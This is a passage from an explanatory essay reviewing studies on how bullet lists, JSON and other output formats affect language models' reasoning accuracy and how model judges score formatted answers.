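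Several of these studies use RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, to show that a remedy has done no harm, but this check is also weak. Models already score close to the maximum on it, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore choose correctly by recognising the box, without checking the mathematics.

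Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them, which needs no training. This would stop a judge from rewarding Markdown, as long as the conversion doesn't change the content. But it would not restore reasoning that the writer left out. Without its bullets and bold labels, the library answer would have the same gap, and the judge would still have to notice it.

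## Whether list format changes a language model's reasoning

The complaint about 3M's planners was that lists let them avoid working out how their points were connected. Asking a language model for a list may have the same effect, or the model may reason just as well but show less of its reasoning.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Writing out intermediate steps therefore helps it reach the answer. Many current models write long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer, so most of the reasoning is done before the first bullet.

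Suppose a model like this wrote the library answer. It may have thought "these people already come on Saturdays, so they might just switch days" in its hidden reasoning, then left that out to keep the bullets short. Or it may never have considered this. The councillor can't tell which happened from the bullets, or by asking the model afterwards whether visitors would switch days, because it may work that out for the first time when asked.

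### Working written in bullets

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the effect of bullets on older models that show all their working. They gave the models maths questions with 31 different instructions about how to write the working. These are some of the results on one set of 500 questions, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
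|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81% (586) | 81% (324) | 74% (552) |
| Only use bullet points | 75% (185) | 76% (167) | 70% (194) |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% (189) | 77% (173) | 68% (217) |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79% (222) | 77% (130) | 63% (304) |
| Only give the final answer | 42% (10) | 48% (8) | 43% (20) |

Each model scored four to six points lower when it reasoned in bullets, but its reasoning was also about half to two-thirds shorter. Two models scored slightly higher with ungrammatical reasoning of about the same length than with bullets, and the third scored slightly lower, but these differences could be chance. The researchers conclude that length matters far more than form. Each question seems to need a minimum amount of written reasoning. On one problem, Claude answered correctly under nearly every instruction that led it to write more than about 53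 tokens, and incorrectly under nearly all the others.

These results partly support the critics of lists, because the models wrote out less of their reasoning and got more answers wrong when asked for bullets. But a model that wrote longer bullets would probably have lost little accuracy.

### JSON, XML and headings

Most research on output format concerns formats that software can read, such as JSON, which puts each piece of an answer in a labelled field. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in such formats. The formats had just two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so the models could still write out their reasoning.

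Later studies found that the loss depends on the model. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with hidden reasoning switched off. One format, Markdown with just two headings, "Reasoning" and "Answer", lowered the maths accuracy of all six downloadable models by 1.4 to 4.3 points. For three newer commercial models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.5.

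Two remedies recovered most of the loss in the downloadable models. One was to let the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step. The other was to turn on hidden reasoning. The amount of hidden reasoning depended mainly on the question, and very little of it was about the format.

Hidden reasoning did not prevent writing quality from falling, however. When GPT-5 nano had to write essays and similar pieces in the typesetting language LaTeX, a model judge's scores fell by 7.9 points with hidden reasoning on. They fell by only 1.1 points when GPT-5 nano wrote freely first and converted the text afterwards. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the judge was probably not just reacting to the markup.

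*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared a JSON prompt with a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis, a control that many format studies lack. On 100 hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7% with the prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. But the length limit cut off about half of its JSON answers, and with a higher limit it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 53.7% with prose to 34.3% with JSON without hitting the limit, so the limit can't explain its lower score.

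Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with either prompt, but two later runs with the same JSON format gave 60% and 63%, which makes the first result less reliable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The largest drops came from formats with little or no room for reasoning. GPT-4o mini fell from 60% to 10% when it had to put its answer straight into a function call, a message meant for another program. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when its JSON contained only an answer, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a field for reasoning.

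The order of the parts of an answer can also affect reasoning. On logic puzzles, a small Nemotron model often began its free-form answers with a table, filled in before it had worked through the clues. Early mistakes in the table led to others. When the model answered in JSON, it reasoned first, and its accuracy rose by about eight points. A model that starts with bold conclusions and then writes bullets to support them could go wrong in the same way.

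### Answers without bullets, commas or "therefore"

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, did the reverse of what the critics' complaint suggests and forbade bullets. They asked seven models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview, with and without one of eight restrictions. A model judge, GPT-4o, then saw the two answers side by side and scored how comprehensive each was. The study gives results for each restriction for four of the models:

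| Forbidden | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets and other lists | −2.8% | −16.8% | −15.4% | −18.4% |
| "However", "therefore" and three similar words | −16.0% | −22.5% | −27.2% | −36.5% |
| The word "the" | −20.4% | −24.2% | −32.0% | −50.7% |
| Semicolons | −12.8% | −25.6% | −32.6% | −41.5% |
| Colons | −17.0% | −28.3% | −30.4% | −44.3% |
| Commas | −23.5% | −31.0% | −42.1% | −71.0% |
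| Commas and colons | −35.1% | −31.7% | −41.2% | −71.1% |
| Commas and lists | −10.9% | −26.6% | −26.7% | −51.0% |

The other three models, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B, lost between 35% and 38% on average.

Forbidding lists did the least damage in all four models. Forbidding "however" and "therefore" did more, and forbidding "the" did more still. These results don't show that the models need connectives to reason, because "the" doesn't connect claims and the models could still use "but", "so" and "because".

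Forbidding both commas and lists harmed the models' answers less than forbidding commas alone, which would be surprising if the models needed lists to organise a full answer. The ban on lists came with an instruction to write "in flowing prose paragraphs", which may have prompted the models to write more.

The restrictions seem to have triggered a tendency to answer briefly. Telling Qwen 2.5 not to open with phrases like "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. The researchers attribute this to the training that turns a model into an assistant, which they think makes good answers depend on a few templates. Versions of three of the models that lacked this training lost much less overall, and two of them gave better answers when lists were forbidden.

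The models could still write long answers without commas or the word "the". When they answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey the restriction, Llama and Mistral kept over 90% of the original length, compared with about half when they had to obey it from the start. However, the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive that the single-step prompt lacked. The researchers did not test rewriting with the ban on lists.

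### The judge's taste for lists

Some of the loss from forbidding lists may come from the judge. Its instructions counted "structured explanation" as part of a comprehensive answer, which gave answers with numbered steps an advantage. Model judges often prefer lists even without such instructions.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini score Llama's answers one at a time, with instructions to ignore formatting. Forbidding lists caused no loss in this test, compared with 12.9% when GPT-4o mini judged the answers side by side without that instruction. The researchers conclude that a judge can't detect what is missing without the fuller answer for comparison. That is plausible, because the loss from forbidding "however" and "therefore" also fell, from 19.1% to 0.5%. But they also changed the instruction about formatting, so a preference for lists may explain part of the difference.

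Ten people with scientific training compared answers from three of the models without knowing which answers were restricted. They rated the restricted answers 17% to 47% less comprehensive, so the overall loss was not limited to model judges' ratings. Of the four measures of content, correctness fell least, by 6% to 22%. But the raters' scoring guide also mentioned "structured explanation", and the study doesn't report their ratings for the ban on lists separately.

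Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and check which ones survived in the restricted version. Without lists, answers to eight questions kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims. The check ignores new claims, so the answers may have lost less content than this suggests. Mistral's answers without lists were slightly longer than the originals and nearly as comprehensive in the judge's view, yet kept only 59% of the claims, presumably because they made other points instead. To tell how much of the drop comes from removing lists, the researchers would need to know how many claims survive when a model simply answers the same question twice.

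### Swapping one connective

*Where Reasoning Breaks* (Park and Lei, 2026) examines the connectives in a model's written reasoning. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and it is uncertain how to continue when several words are about equally likely. In Gemma 3 4B, this happened at 41% of connectives but only 7% of other words. Park and Lei then replaced one connective with another ("therefore" might become "unless") and let the model finish.

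On a set of logic puzzles, this turned 41% of correct solutions into wrong ones, and 16% of wrong solutions into correct ones. On a second set of deduction problems, they compared several kinds of swap:

| Change to one word | Correct solutions that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Connective to a random connective | 22.8% |
| Connective to one of the same kind, such as "but" to "however" | 21.7% |
| Another uncertain word to a random word | 13.0% |

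The gap between the first and third rows suggests that models are unusually easy to disrupt at connectives. The interruption itself may cause the errors, rather than the new word stating the wrong relation, because changing "but" to "however" should preserve the logic and yet did almost as much harm as a random swap. But Park and Lei point out that the swaps most likely to repair a wrong solution changed the relation, for instance from "therefore" to "for example".

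They also tried to improve the models' choice of connectives by adjusting the models' internal activity, by training them on pairs of better and worse connectives, and by "branching", in which a model tries several connectives, writes 20 more tokens after each and keeps the continuation it is most confident about. They tested four models on five sets of logic problems.

For three of the four models, the gains were small. Branching raised Gemma 3 4B's score on the logic puzzles from 38.8% to 42.0%. Averaged over all five sets, branching raised that model's score by 1.5 points and Phi-4-mini's by 0.9, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 0.6. Training on connectives raised Phi-4-mini's score on one set from 93.6% to 96.6%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained much more from branching, rising from 70.2% to 92.5% on the deduction problems. But beam search, a standard method that follows several continuations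 at once and doesn't single out connectives, reached 91.3%, so better connectives may not explain the gain.

None of this shows what happens when a model leaves out connectives, as lists usually do. The maths tests in which models worked with only numbers or equations come closer. Without ordinary sentences, GPT-4o lost two points, Claude lost four and Llama lost 11. An equation already shows how its parts are related, so leaving out connectives might do more harm in an argument about library visits.

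### When the right answer is a list

Some questions are best answered with a list. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions whose correct answers have three to ten items. One is which songs that Bruno Mars both performed and choreographed were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024. The answer is "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". Each song qualifies independently of the others, so the list leaves out no reasoning that the reader needs.

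A program matches each item in a model's answer to one in the reference answer, and a judge model grades each pair. The score falls if the tested model leaves out items or invents them. A separate score measures whether it used the right kind of list.

GPT-5.4 was the best of the models tested without hidden reasoning, scoring 36.5% for facts and 87.2% for format. Qwen 3.5 122B scored 18.9% and 82.2%, so most of its lists had the right format but many wrong or missing items. Claude Sonnet 4.6's factual score rose from 28.0% to 83.0% when it was given the Wikipedia page containing the answer. It still had to write a list but no longer had to remember the facts, which suggests that layout was not the main problem.

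Separate items also make checking easier. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that a judge agreed closely with people when it marked a list item by item, but poorly when it gave one verdict on the whole list. A judge can check "Treasure" without reading the rest of the answer. But checking the library's survey figure on its own would miss the mistake, which is in what the consultant concluded from it.

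### Less reasoning or less on the page

The evidence for weaker reasoning comes mainly from models that had to work through a problem and format the answer in the same text, especially when the format left little or no room for the working. The shorter answers about vaccines and job interviews look more like weaker expression, since the models could write much fuller answers under the same restrictions. When lists were banned, some of the loss may only reflect lower scores from a judge biased toward structured answers.

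A current model that reasons before it answers will probably reason about as well when someone asks for bullets, but its answer may still leave out some of that reasoning. To test this, researchers could take a model whose full reasoning they can read and give it the library's survey many times, asking for bullets half the time and paragraphs the other half. If the reasoning mentions equally often for both formats that visitors might switch days, but the bulleted answers leave this out more often, the list format is hiding reasoning the model had already done. If the reasoning itself mentions it less often when researchers ask for bullets, the critics' complaint about human planners applies to models too.
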